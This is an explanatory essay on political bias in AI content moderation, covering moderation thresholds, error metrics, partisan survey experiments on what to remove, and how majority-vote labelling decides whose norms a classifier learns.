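# Political Bias in AI Content Moderation: Whose Norms a Moderation Model Enforces

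## How a moderation model decides, and what political bias in it can mean

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, which it removes, and which it keeps up with a warning or a smaller audience. Large platforms give most of this work to a moderation model, software that determines whether a post breaks a rule. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), automated systems now decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires a human, and staff mostly measure how well the systems perform. But people write the rules and disagree about them, often along political lines. A complaint that a moderation model is "politically biased" may therefore be about the software or about the rule it applies.

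A video posted on Facebook in 2024 shows a woman confronting a transgender woman for using the women's bathroom at an American university. The caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why anyone tolerates "this". Nine users reported the post, but Meta, which owns Facebook, left it up. A majority of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, agreed with Meta in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). Every member found that the post complied with the hateful conduct rules Meta had adopted in January 2025. Under the older rules, a minority would have removed it as a call for exclusion and a denial that transgender people exist.

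Mastodon.social, a server run by a German charity, has a different norm. Mastodon's *Community Standards* forbid intentional misgendering and treat arguing against someone's correct pronouns as a violation. The woman in the footage says she is a "trans girl" and the caption calls her male, so the post would probably be removed there, though this is an interpretation of the rule and not a ruling by Mastodon. Two moderation models that each applied their own community's rules perfectly would therefore return opposite verdicts on the post.

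Meta told the Oversight Board that the caption would have broken Facebook's bullying policy if the woman in the video had reported it herself. The decision therefore depended on who reported it, which a model cannot determine from the text.

### From post to action

In the design that Meta (2022) described, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers. The technology learns from the reviewers' decisions.

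The division of labour is easy to see at Bluesky, a smaller social network, because its rule engine is open source. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) documents that Bluesky sends each posted image to Hive, a commercial classifier, which returns scores for 128 classes of content. Bluesky selects 16 of those classes and sets the fixed cut-offs that its own program uses to turn scores into labels.

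That cut-off is the threshold. A system may have more than one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design in which the software decides the clear cases at both ends and passes the middle to people. Staffing can also set the cut-off. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system that ranks tweets by hate score and sends the top share to moderators. That share is the number of tweets the moderators can read divided by the number posted. If more moderators are hired for one language, the effective threshold in that language drops, even if the policy stays the same.

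*SoK*, a survey of fourteen platforms by Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022), distinguishes "hard" moderation, which removes a flagged post, from "soft" moderation, such as warning labels and reduced reach. A user whose post is removed can usually appeal. At Bluesky, people review every appeal. Under Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), users can still appeal, and humans make the final decision on disabled accounts. The second review is not independent, because it relies on the platform's own policy, training and tools. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* therefore treats a reversal as a concession by the platform, not as independent proof of the right decision. Because the review applies the platform's existing policy, an appeal doesn't help a user who thinks the rule itself is wrong.

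Different kinds of model can make the prediction at the start of the process. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, not from the text of the policy. Raters mark thousands of posts as violating or not, and the model learns which patterns of words go with each label. If the examples are unbalanced, the model learns that imbalance. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google sister company, that rated harmless comments as toxic when they contained words like "gay" or "muslim". Jigsaw's researchers improved it by adding more neutral sentences with those words to the training data.

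A general language model judges from instructions. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe the form that Meta's researchers tested. The prompt joins an instruction, the policy and the post. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a label, and the system reads off the probability the model attaches to "violation". The post counts as violating if

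P(violation | prompt) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold, which engineers tune on held-out examples. With this arrangement a platform can change a rule by editing text, a shift that *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes.

The Meta experiments give some reason to doubt that a model which explains itself is easier to check than one that returns only a score. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the right label, its reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced justifications to fit the label. They had to add separate rewards for the quality of the reasoning. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the probability also tends to be near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold τ changes little. To address this, they sampled several lines of reasoning for the same post and averaged the probabilities.

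By the spring of 2025, Meta was using language models trained on its Community Standards to take posts out of human review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts did not violate those standards, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

### Where somebody's norms get in

Norms enter at five points: the definition of the harm, the raters, the training text, the instructions and the threshold.

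A sample prompt in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) includes the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts". One dataset in that paper has labels for hate speech, meaning attacks on protected groups, which normally don't include liberals. Another has labels for toxicity, which covers anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that might discourage people from joining a conversation, and the comment probably fits that definition. The paper uses the single label "toxic" for both datasets and for another labelled for "offensiveness". This is convenient for an experiment, but a platform that trained a model on such merged labels would be enforcing politeness under what it calls a ban on hate. The overlap is large in practice. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined the 0.5% of tweets that scored as most hateful in each language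 and found that an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but did not target any protected group.

Even with the definition fixed, raters apply it differently. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had Americans label social media posts about US elections. Raters further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech, though the correlation was weak, about 0.14. Raters agreed with one another on 91% of hate speech judgments, but their agreement score was 0.32 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

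A language model's training text also affects its judgments. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reviews earlier research that found measurable political leanings in models after pretraining, the stage at which they learn from huge collections of text. Those leanings led to unequal treatment of different identity groups. Instructions can also introduce political leanings. The same paper tests personas, which are descriptions of a person whose politics the model is to adopt before it judges posts. An ordinary policy text is an instruction too, and it may use one political side's vocabulary. The Oversight Board asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy, arguing that Meta must frame its rules neutrally.

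The remaining choice is the threshold for removal. Suppose the model gives a post probability p of breaking the rule, and leaving up a violation is c times as bad as removing an innocent post. Leaving the post up then has an expected harm of c × p, and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so removal is better when p is greater than 1/(1 + c). Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, derive this rule. In their examples, the threshold should be 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 91% if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss.

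A company cannot determine c from data, however much it has. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was fairly open about this when he announced in January 2025 that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. He called the change "a tradeoff" and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model reads 100 posts, of which 20 really break the rule.

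| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The flag rate is the share of all posts that the model flags, 24 of 100, or 24%. Recall is the share of violations that it flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, 16 of 24, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of non-violating posts that it flags, 8 of 80, or 10%.

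Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the same eight mistakes, but they use different totals, and the difference matters a lot when violations are rare. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, but only one post in a thousand breaks the rule, then out of 100,000 posts the model catches 80 violations and wrongly flags 9,990 other posts, so precision falls below 1%.

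The choice of total also explains why two of Meta's error rates differ so much. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, rather than of the posts Meta acted on.

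Both figures depend on somebody deciding which row of the table a post belongs in. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples posts it has acted on and has people relabel them under its own policies. High precision therefore means that Meta applies its own rules consistently, but it doesn't measure whether those rules are fair. Measurements can also change when the review process does. The measured rate of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and ran their reviews.

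### Four meanings of "politically biased"

American conservatives were accusing platforms of censoring them by 2018, before general language models were involved. In June 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to limit platforms' legal immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, to push them towards politically neutral moderation. Other critics say that automated moderation silences the minorities it is supposed to protect. The two groups are often talking about different measurements.

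They may mean that a model treats the same words differently depending on the target or the speaker. For example, it might flag "Republicans are idiots" but pass "Democrats are idiots". A same-sentence test checks for this by changing only the group named. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also wrongly flagged replies that opposed hate and missed coded hate speech. A model can also react to the speaker if it has information about them. The sample prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper includes the user's name, bio, country and recent posts.

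A moderation policy can require unequal treatment of this kind. Mastodon tells its users that moderators "apply context" when marginalised people express frustration about oppression, so a model that ignored who was speaking would violate that policy.

A critic may instead mean that the model makes more mistakes against one side. Overall accuracy can hide this. If a model makes ten errors on 100 posts from the left and ten on 100 posts from the right, its accuracy is 90% for both. But if the errors on one side are all innocent posts wrongly flagged, and those on the other are all missed violations, one side loses legitimate posts while the other keeps posts that break the rules. *Beyond Hate* (2026) therefore subtracts the false positive rate (the share of innocent posts flagged) from the false negative rate (the share of violations missed). A positive result indicates a lenient model, and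 a negative result indicates a heavy-handed one. Comparing the sides this way requires agreement on which posts are violations.

The complaint in its most familiar public form is that one side gets sanctioned more often. This needs only a count of outcomes, but it is hard to interpret, because the two sides may not break the rules equally often. (When they don't, an imperfect model cannot come out equal on every measure at once.)

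*Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020) illustrates this problem on YouTube. It compared January and June 2018 snapshots of 84,068 comments under 258 political videos, treating comments that had disappeared as moderated. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared significantly more often. The researchers then matched comments on factors they regarded as legitimate grounds for moderation, or as drawing moderators' attention: swearing, the video's views, likes and dislikes, its extremeness, and whether it contained misinformation. After matching, left and right did not differ significantly, so YouTube failed a test of equal outcomes overall but passed one that looked only at comparable comments.

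How much this result shows about bias depends on whether one accepts the factors the study controlled for. Someone who thinks fact-checkers lean left will not want to control for their verdicts. Jiang and colleagues simulated slightly biased fact-checkers and the result held, though some more extreme assumptions could overturn it. The study also recorded the politics of the videos but not of the commenters, so it cannot establish whether YouTube treated conservative users differently.

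Finally, a model's verdicts may match one side's judgments better than the other's. Researchers can test for this without an official right answer by asking raters on the left and on the right which posts should come down, then comparing their answers with the model's. Any verdict on the bathroom video will match one side's view, so the comparison makes sense only over many posts.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that enforced Mastodon's misgendering rule without error would flag the same wording whoever posted it, and would make no more mistakes against conservatives than against anyone else. But if conservatives misgender people more often, it would sanction them more often, and it would probably agree with progressive raters more than with conservative ones. Conversely, a model might flag insults against one party and pass identical insults against the other.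 If its removals of posts about immigration or policing offset the difference, both sides would lose the same number of posts, and counting removals would not reveal the bias.

Who can fix a model depends on which test it fails. Bakalar and colleagues separate fairness in a policy from fairness in its implementation, and assign failures of implementation to the engineers and failures of policy to the people who wrote it. Retraining the flawless Mastodon model would not help a conservative who objects to the misgendering rule, because the model already applies the rule correctly.

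## How far people of different politics disagree about what to remove

Surveys of Americans suggest that Republicans and Democrats often agree on which posts are worst but disagree about how bad a post must be before a platform removes it. Not all political disputes about moderation are like this. A conservative who objects to Mastodon's misgendering rule and a progressive who supports it, for example, want different posts removed.

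If two groups rank posts in the same order, from most to least deserving of removal, and disagree only about how many to remove, a platform can at least set its moderation model's threshold between the two preferences. No threshold will suit both groups if they rank the posts differently.

### When both sides know a headline is false

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) tests three reasons why partisans might disagree about removing misinformation. Partisans may disagree about what is true (a "fact gap"), want to keep falsehoods that help their own party ("party promotion"), or disagree about whether platforms should remove false content at all (a "preference gap").

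In the summer of 2021, the polling company Ipsos ran the experiment with 1,120 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each saw two headlines from a set of 18 false ones, one favoring their own party and one favoring the other. One pro-Republican headline claimed that Joe Biden had violated his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Every headline came with a note that fact-checkers had established it was false. Respondents then said whether the platform should remove the headline, whether removing it would be censorship, and whether they would report it as harmful.

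The analysis comes down to a short equation for each party:

P(remove) = γ + β × own side

Here "own side" is 1 if the headline suits the respondent's party and 0 if it suits the other. The difference between the two parties' values of γ is the preference gap, and β measures party promotion. For Democrats γ was 0.75 and β was −0.11, so they wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited Democrats. For Republicans γ was 0.34 and β was about zero, so they wanted to remove about a third of the headlines, whichever party benefited.

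Only Democrats favoured their own side, and the preference gap of 41 points was nearly four times as large as that effect. The parties also split on the other two questions. 65% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats considered removal censorship, while 27% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats would have reported the headline.

Despite the fact-checkers' note, respondents rated a fifth of the headlines as accurate. Republicans believed 32% of the headlines that suited them and 21% of the others, while Democrats believed 25% and 11%. To check whether these differences in belief explained the preference gap, the researchers repeated the analysis using only people who agreed that the headline was false, and then using only eight headlines that both parties disbelieved to a similar degree. The gap remained both times.

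Appel and colleagues estimated that about 62% of the Democrats' leniency towards their own side arose because they found the friendly headlines more believable, which leaves a direct effect of roughly four points. That estimate assumes that nothing else influenced both belief and the wish to remove a headline. The experiment could not guarantee this because it did not randomise what people believed.

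In five studies, Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray found that people censor material that seems harmful and false to them, and that this material often comes from political opponents (*Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*). A person could therefore sincerely apply the rule "remove dangerous falsehoods", with no intention of favouring a party, and still remove mostly the other side's posts.

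People may also behave differently when they choose which posts to judge. Martel (2024) points to evidence that participants in community fact-checking are more likely to flag posts from the other side. Appel and colleagues assigned the headlines, so their participants could not seek out opponents' mistakes. A platform that relies on user reports lets people choose what to flag, so it gets the more partisan behaviour.

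The preference gap is not necessarily permanent. Appel and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lindner and Nosek in which Democrats were more eager than Republicans to protect free speech. By 2023, Democrats had become much more supportive than Republicans of government restrictions on false information, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor restrictions on false information, violent content online*. Party leaders may have taught their supporters these positions, or the parties may attract people with different values.

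Appel and colleagues suggest that Republicans may oppose removal because they expect it to mainly affect their own side, since Republican-leaning misinformation is more common on social media. That would complicate the paper's result, because some of the preference gap would reflect party interest in the rule rather than in individual headlines. An experiment that balances the headlines between the parties can't detect this motive.

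### When a post attacks a group

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that Republicans did not give priority to protecting white people from hate speech. Agreement on hate speech had seemed less likely because American parties have ties to different social groups, and the researchers had expected Republicans to give priority to protecting white people and Democrats to protecting minorities.

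In a December 2023 experiment, 3,357 Americans saw descriptions of hostile posts that varied at random in the group under attack (Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people), the poster's party, the poster's position in society, and the severity of the language, which ran from criticism through incivility and dehumanisation to incitement. Participants imagined running the platform and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account. The questions avoided the word "censor", which might have prompted partisan answers.

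Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to act against attacks on Black people and Jews than against attacks on white people, and both removed more as the language got worse. Neither was harder on posters from the opposing party. Republicans were no harder on college professors than on private citizens, although the researchers predicted they would be. The only clear difference over targets was that Democrats were more likely to act against attacks on Palestinians than against attacks on white people, while Republicans treated the two groups alike.

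Democrats were more likely than Republicans to remove nearly every kind of post, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points. This held even for attacks on white people and posts written by Democrats.

Participants also guessed how a typical member of each party would decide, and both parties misjudged each other. Democrats thought Republicans would remove more attacks on white people, and fewer attacks on Black people, than they actually did. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on white people and on Jews. Someone who holds these beliefs will probably see a partisan motive in a moderation decision that the other party would not have made either.

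In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) describe earlier findings as mixed on whether people favor their own side. In one experiment they cite, by Munzert and colleagues, Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from people who shared their ideology, and more protective when their own side was the target.

### How both results can hold

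The two American papers have fairly similar findings, though their titles sound contradictory. In both experiments Democrats wanted more removed, and party loyalty explained little of the difference. Solomon and colleagues call the result agreement because they mainly compare priorities, such as whether Republicans, like Democrats, act more readily against an attack on Black people than against one on white people. Appel and colleagues compare the share of false headlines that each party wants removed, which can differ even when the parties' priorities match.

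Under the threshold rule that Bakalar and colleagues derived, a person who thinks leaving up a violation is twice as bad as removing an innocent post should remove anything with more than a 33% chance of being a violation. A person who thinks leaving it up is half as bad should remove only posts above 67%. Even if they estimate the chances identically, they will disagree about whether to remove every post between 33% and 67%.

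How far the parties disagree also depends on the type of content. They were 35 points apart on removing false headlines, clearly more than they usually are on hate speech, though the surveys used different samples and questions. Republican politicians have for years called the removal of online content censorship, and that complaint is stronger when a company removes falsehoods, because the company has to decide what is true.

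A further difference limits how much the findings of Solomon and colleagues can reassure a platform. Their participants read descriptions that stated which group the posts attacked and how severe the language was. On a real platform, someone has to work out both from the post itself.

### People who label real posts

In the first study of *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five had anti-Black content, five contained swearing but attacked no group, and five were in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

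The more conservative raters were, the less racist they tended to rate the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Raters who more strongly believed that offensive speech should be free from restriction also tended to rate the posts as less racist (−0.47), and scores on a scale of racist beliefs had the strongest correlation (−0.57). Squaring these correlations shows that political leaning is associated with about 19% of the variation in ratings, and racist beliefs with about 32%. These shares can't be added together because the traits overlap.

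For posts in African American English, the relationship was reversed. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist (0.09), as were conservatives (0.08, just short of statistical significance). Neither trait predicted whether raters found the posts offensive.

A second study, closer to a real labelling job, had 173 raters and 571 posts, with six raters per post. This time conservatives did rate African American English as more offensive and more racist. Political leaning no longer significantly predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts, but racist beliefs still did. The political effect is therefore less stable than the first study's large correlations suggest.

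Even so, this disagreement is of a different kind from the one Solomon and colleagues found. Conservative raters were more lenient about one kind of post and stricter about others, including posts with swearing, where conservatism had a correlation of 0.17 with finding a post offensive. A platform can't settle this disagreement by moving its removal threshold, because the two groups rank the posts differently.

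Some of the dispute may be about racial politics more than tolerance of abuse. One post in the anti-Black category said "I don't like black doctors", which is hard to defend. Another asked why there is no white history month, which many conservatives would probably call a political opinion. The scale for racist beliefs has a similar problem because it counts denial of racial inequality as well as resentment of minorities. The raters also gave their own reactions, with no policy to apply. Sap and colleagues note that many datasets give raters detailed definitions, which could reduce the variation.

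They also ran a pilot comparison with Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier. On the anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was borderline statistically significant. Both correlations are weak, so the classifier did not match either group well.

The election posts in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* seem to point in the opposite direction, since raters on the right saw more hate speech in them, although ideology accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The instructions help to explain this because they defined hate speech to include false statements that damage a person's reputation, so a post that smeared a politician could qualify without attacking any race or religion. Raters on the right applied another label, "speculation", slightly less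 often (a correlation of −0.07).

The sample is a bigger reason for caution than the small correlation. Only 34 people did the labelling. Three were Republicans, and six called themselves conservative or very conservative. The statistical tests used about 3,000 judgments, but judgments by the same person are not independent, and one or two unusual raters could have moved the result. The result is therefore weak evidence about conservatives in general. But it does show that "conservatives flag less hate speech" is not a safe general rule, because whether they do depends on what the label covers.

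Raters differ by gender as well as by politics. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found that women wanted slightly more comments removed than men did, although women did not rate the same comments as more toxic. The way a platform combines raters' judgments determines whose standard it applies.

### What people want from AI systems themselves

People may judge what AI systems produce by a different standard than what users post. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 about the moderation of AI output. Respondents rated how important four goals were to them when they chose an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

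| Goal | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Support was lowest in both countries for promoting positive social values, the goal that most openly requires a company to choose a vision of society. Democratic Party and German Green supporters gave more weight to all four goals than other respondents did. People on the left also cared more about accuracy, safety and reducing bias, but in the two countries combined, ideology did not predict support for promoting social values.

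Unexpectedly, people who value free speech highly gave more weight here to accuracy, safety and reducing bias, although in studies of social media they tend to resist moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a machine's output as speech that deserves protection. If that is right, a platform can infer little from a survey showing support for "AI moderation" about whether users want an AI system to remove their own posts. It therefore matters whether a survey question describes restricting AI output or using AI to moderate users' posts.

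### Where the gap is widest

Threats of violence divide partisans least, in that majorities on both sides want platforms to act. Solomon and colleagues found that between 64% and 85% of participants, depending on party, would deactivate an account that posted violent speech against a racial or ethnic group. A ten-country survey by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the University of Oxford likewise found that most people, including in the United States, want physical threats and defamation restricted (TUM, *Majority support moderation on social media platforms*, 2025).

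The parties also differed little over posts that merely criticised a group, and were only about four points apart on deactivating the account. The widest gap, almost 25 points, was over removing dehumanising language, which is harsh but does not call for violence.

How much people disagree about removing false claims depends on what the claims are about. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, gave 2,564 Americans 16 cases each, covering four kinds of misinformation. Overall, respondents chose to remove Holocaust denial in 71% of cases, election denial in 69%, anti-vaccination claims in 66% and climate change denial in 58%. Republicans split almost evenly on the first three and mostly preferred to leave climate change denial up. Severe consequences, such as deaths, raised the chance of removal by nine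 percentage points, while the poster's party made little difference.

Milder sanctions than removal may narrow some of these gaps but probably won't close them. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh, 2023) reports a survey of 398 Americans about misleading and offensive search results. Warnings were the most popular response and complete removal the least popular, but more conservative users were more likely to oppose moderation.

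When abuse is blatant, the target's identity has little effect on whether people want it removed. Theocharis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. They varied whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, which barely changed the answers. In most of the countries, people on the right were less likely to support removing the post or suspending the account. In all ten, people who put preventing harm ahead of free speech were more likely to support these measures.

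That experiment included sexual orientation, which Solomon and colleagues had left out, but people can recognise the post as abuse without having a view on gender identity. Ordinary arguments about LGBTQ+ people are harder to judge. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, and their labels differed along political lines. A model that wasn't trained on these labels matched those of Democrats and independents about equally well, and those of Republicans less well. The bathroom video on Facebook is a similar case, because people disagree about whether its caption attacks anyone at all. Agreeing on how severely to punish attacks doesn't settle that.

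## How many raters' judgments become one standard

A company training a classifier usually needs one label per post, even when raters disagree, as Republicans and Democrats did about comments on LGBTQ+ news. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, list the common ways to get one: taking a majority vote, averaging the ratings, or asking an expert to decide. The classifier learns only from that label, so a post that split the raters three to two counts the same as one on which all five agreed.

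### What a majority vote does to a minority's standard

Suppose that raters in group A want a certain kind of post removed 30% of the time, and raters in group B want it removed 70% of the time. Five raters, drawn at random from a pool, vote on each post, and three votes are enough to label it for removal. If a is the share of the pool that belongs to group A, the chance that any one rater votes for removal is

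q = 0.3a + 0.7(1 − a)

and the chance of a majority for removal is

P(removal) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

where the terms cover exactly three, four and five votes.

| Pool | Chance that one rater votes for removal | Chance of a removal label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% A, 80% B | 0.62 | 0.72 |

In the pool that is 80% A, 38% of the votes favour removal but only 28% of the posts get a removal label, because a majority vote exaggerates the larger group's lead. Hiring more raters makes this worse for group B, because the label becomes a more reliable measure of what most of the pool wants. With 101 raters per post instead of five, fewer than 1% of the posts would get a removal label.

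Training can then erase what is left of group B's standard. If the classifier can't tell these posts apart, its best estimate is a 28% probability that each one breaks the rule. At a threshold of 50%, it leaves them all up, although 70% of group B's votes were for removal. If the same classifier is trained on labels from the pool that is 20% A, it takes them all down, even though the threshold and the platform's written policy are unchanged.

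A divided pool also produces inconsistent labels. In the even pool, a post's label depends on which five people happened to read it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give the example of two sentences that contain the same phrase but get opposite labels because different raters judged them. Each rater may have been consistent, but the classifier is trained only on the result of the vote, which doesn't show this.

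How much the method of combining ratings matters depends on how often raters disagree. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and there was some disagreement on 85% of the comments. The figure is high partly because the researchers deliberately included more comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot study.

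The researchers chose five raters per comment after another pilot, in which ten people rated each comment. After five ratings, 78% of the comments were within 10% of the ten-person average, and further ratings added little. This is a sensible way to decide how many people to pay, but it treats the pool's average as the target. They summarised the five ratings with the median, which works like a majority vote. The median is at least "moderately toxic" exactly when three or more of the five raters chose that level or a higher one.

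*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority voting as a source of discrimination that typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. But majority voting itself favours whichever group is larger among the raters, and the larger political group among raters may not be the larger one in the country. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 40% of the raters were liberal and 27% were conservative.

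### Whom a pool of raters protects

Chen and Lee used the same ratings to estimate who gains and who loses when the pool of raters changes. After excluding incomplete responses and groups too small to simulate, they had 501,540 judgments by 16,221 people on 102,463 comments. Raters scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether it should be allowed, whether it should be removed, or whether that depended on the context. About 15% of the judgments favored removal. Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents were all more likely than white respondents to want the same comment removed. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents were also slightly more likely to want this than others (33% against 31%).

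In each run of the main simulation, Chen and Lee drew a pool of 20 moderators with a chosen make-up. For each comment, they picked at random one pool member who had rated it, and that person's recorded judgment decided whether it stayed up. They then measured how toxic the surviving comments were according to each group's own ratings. A group's protection is

protection = (average toxicity before − average toxicity after) / average toxicity before

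and they averaged it over 2,000 runs for each make-up.

Groups were generally better protected when they made up more of the rater pool. As the share of men rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. In pools with few LGB raters, protection was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for other users, and the two were equal only when LGB raters made up around 40% of the pool. Black users' protection was nearly 30% in mostly Black pools, but in almost every other pool it was lower than that of any other racial group.

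Chen and Lee also built four pools to match real populations. One matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's volunteer moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men. It gave men 15.0% protection and women 12.1%. A pool that matched the American public gave women 17.5% and men 14.9%. In all four pools, Black users got the least protection of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, and LGB users got 9.3% to 11.4% while other users got 14% to 18%.

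The simplest reason is that Black and LGB people are minorities in the representative pool, at about 15% and 6%. Other people therefore make most of the decisions, and they leave up much of what Black and LGB users find toxic. Majority voting makes it even harder for a small group to change the outcome. Five people drawn from a pool that is 6% LGB would include an LGB majority only about once in 500 draws. When Chen and Lee let majorities of five decide, the pool had to be roughly 70% LGB for LGB users to get equal protection, and roughly 60% Black for Black users to get it.

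In the four realistic pools, letting any one of five raters remove a comment widened the gap between LGB and other users from 4.2–6.4 percentage points under majority voting to 7.6–15.6 points. Most of the raters still come from the larger group, so the extra removals presumably follow that group's objections.

Part of the shortfall may arise because the score measures improvement as a percentage of each group's starting level. On a scale where the average rating was about 1, Black respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than white respondents did, and LGB respondents rated them about 0.28 points more toxic than others did. The same improvement is therefore a smaller percentage for these groups. For example, a drop of 0.15 is 15% of 1.0 but less than 12% of 1.3. Black and LGB respondents' removal decisions also depended less on how toxic they found a comment, so even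 moderators from these groups would leave up some of the comments they rated most toxic.

The benefit of having one's own group in the pool may be somewhat inflated too. Each comment had only about five raters, so roughly six in ten of the Black respondents' ratings were of comments that no other Black respondent had rated. When the simulation makes one of those respondents the moderator, the same person's rating also stands for how toxic Black users find the comment, so the moderator's judgment is likely to match the group's. This overlap affects the majority-vote versions less, because a model estimates the votes of people who hadn't rated a comment, but Chen and Lee calibrated that model on the same paired answers.

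These results are only indirect evidence about political bias. The simulations vary gender, race and sexual orientation, but not party. They also don't model a real platform, because they include no policy or appeals, only Americans' own opinions of comments chosen for being contested. The protection score doesn't count how many innocent comments each pool removed, which matters to people who complain that platforms delete legitimate posts.

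Chen and Lee, who included party as a control variable, found that conservatives were more likely than liberals to want the same comment removed. Solomon and colleagues, by contrast, found Democrats readier than Republicans to remove hate speech. Religion may explain part of Chen and Lee's result, since they did not control for it. Kumar and colleagues did, and they found no significant difference between conservatives and liberals in how often they called a comment toxic. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for people who considered it unimportant. Adding conservatives to a pool of raters would therefore not necessarily make its judgments more lenient.

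### One model for each party

*Hope vs. Hate* comes closer to a political test because its researchers trained separate models on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. One rater from each group labelled each of 3,750 comments on LGBTQ+ news as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The researchers also trained a combined model on the majority labels. They left out the 11.3% of cases in which all three raters chose different labels, so the combined model was not trained on some of the most disputed comments.

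They then further trained three copies of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, each on one group's labels. They ran the three models on 150,000 new comments from the YouTube channels of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. The table gives agreement after correcting for chance.

| Groups compared | Agreement between raters | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
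| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The models reproduced the political pattern in the labels. Their outputs were more alike than the raters' labels, probably because training averages out individual quirks and all three started as the same model, although the comments also differed.

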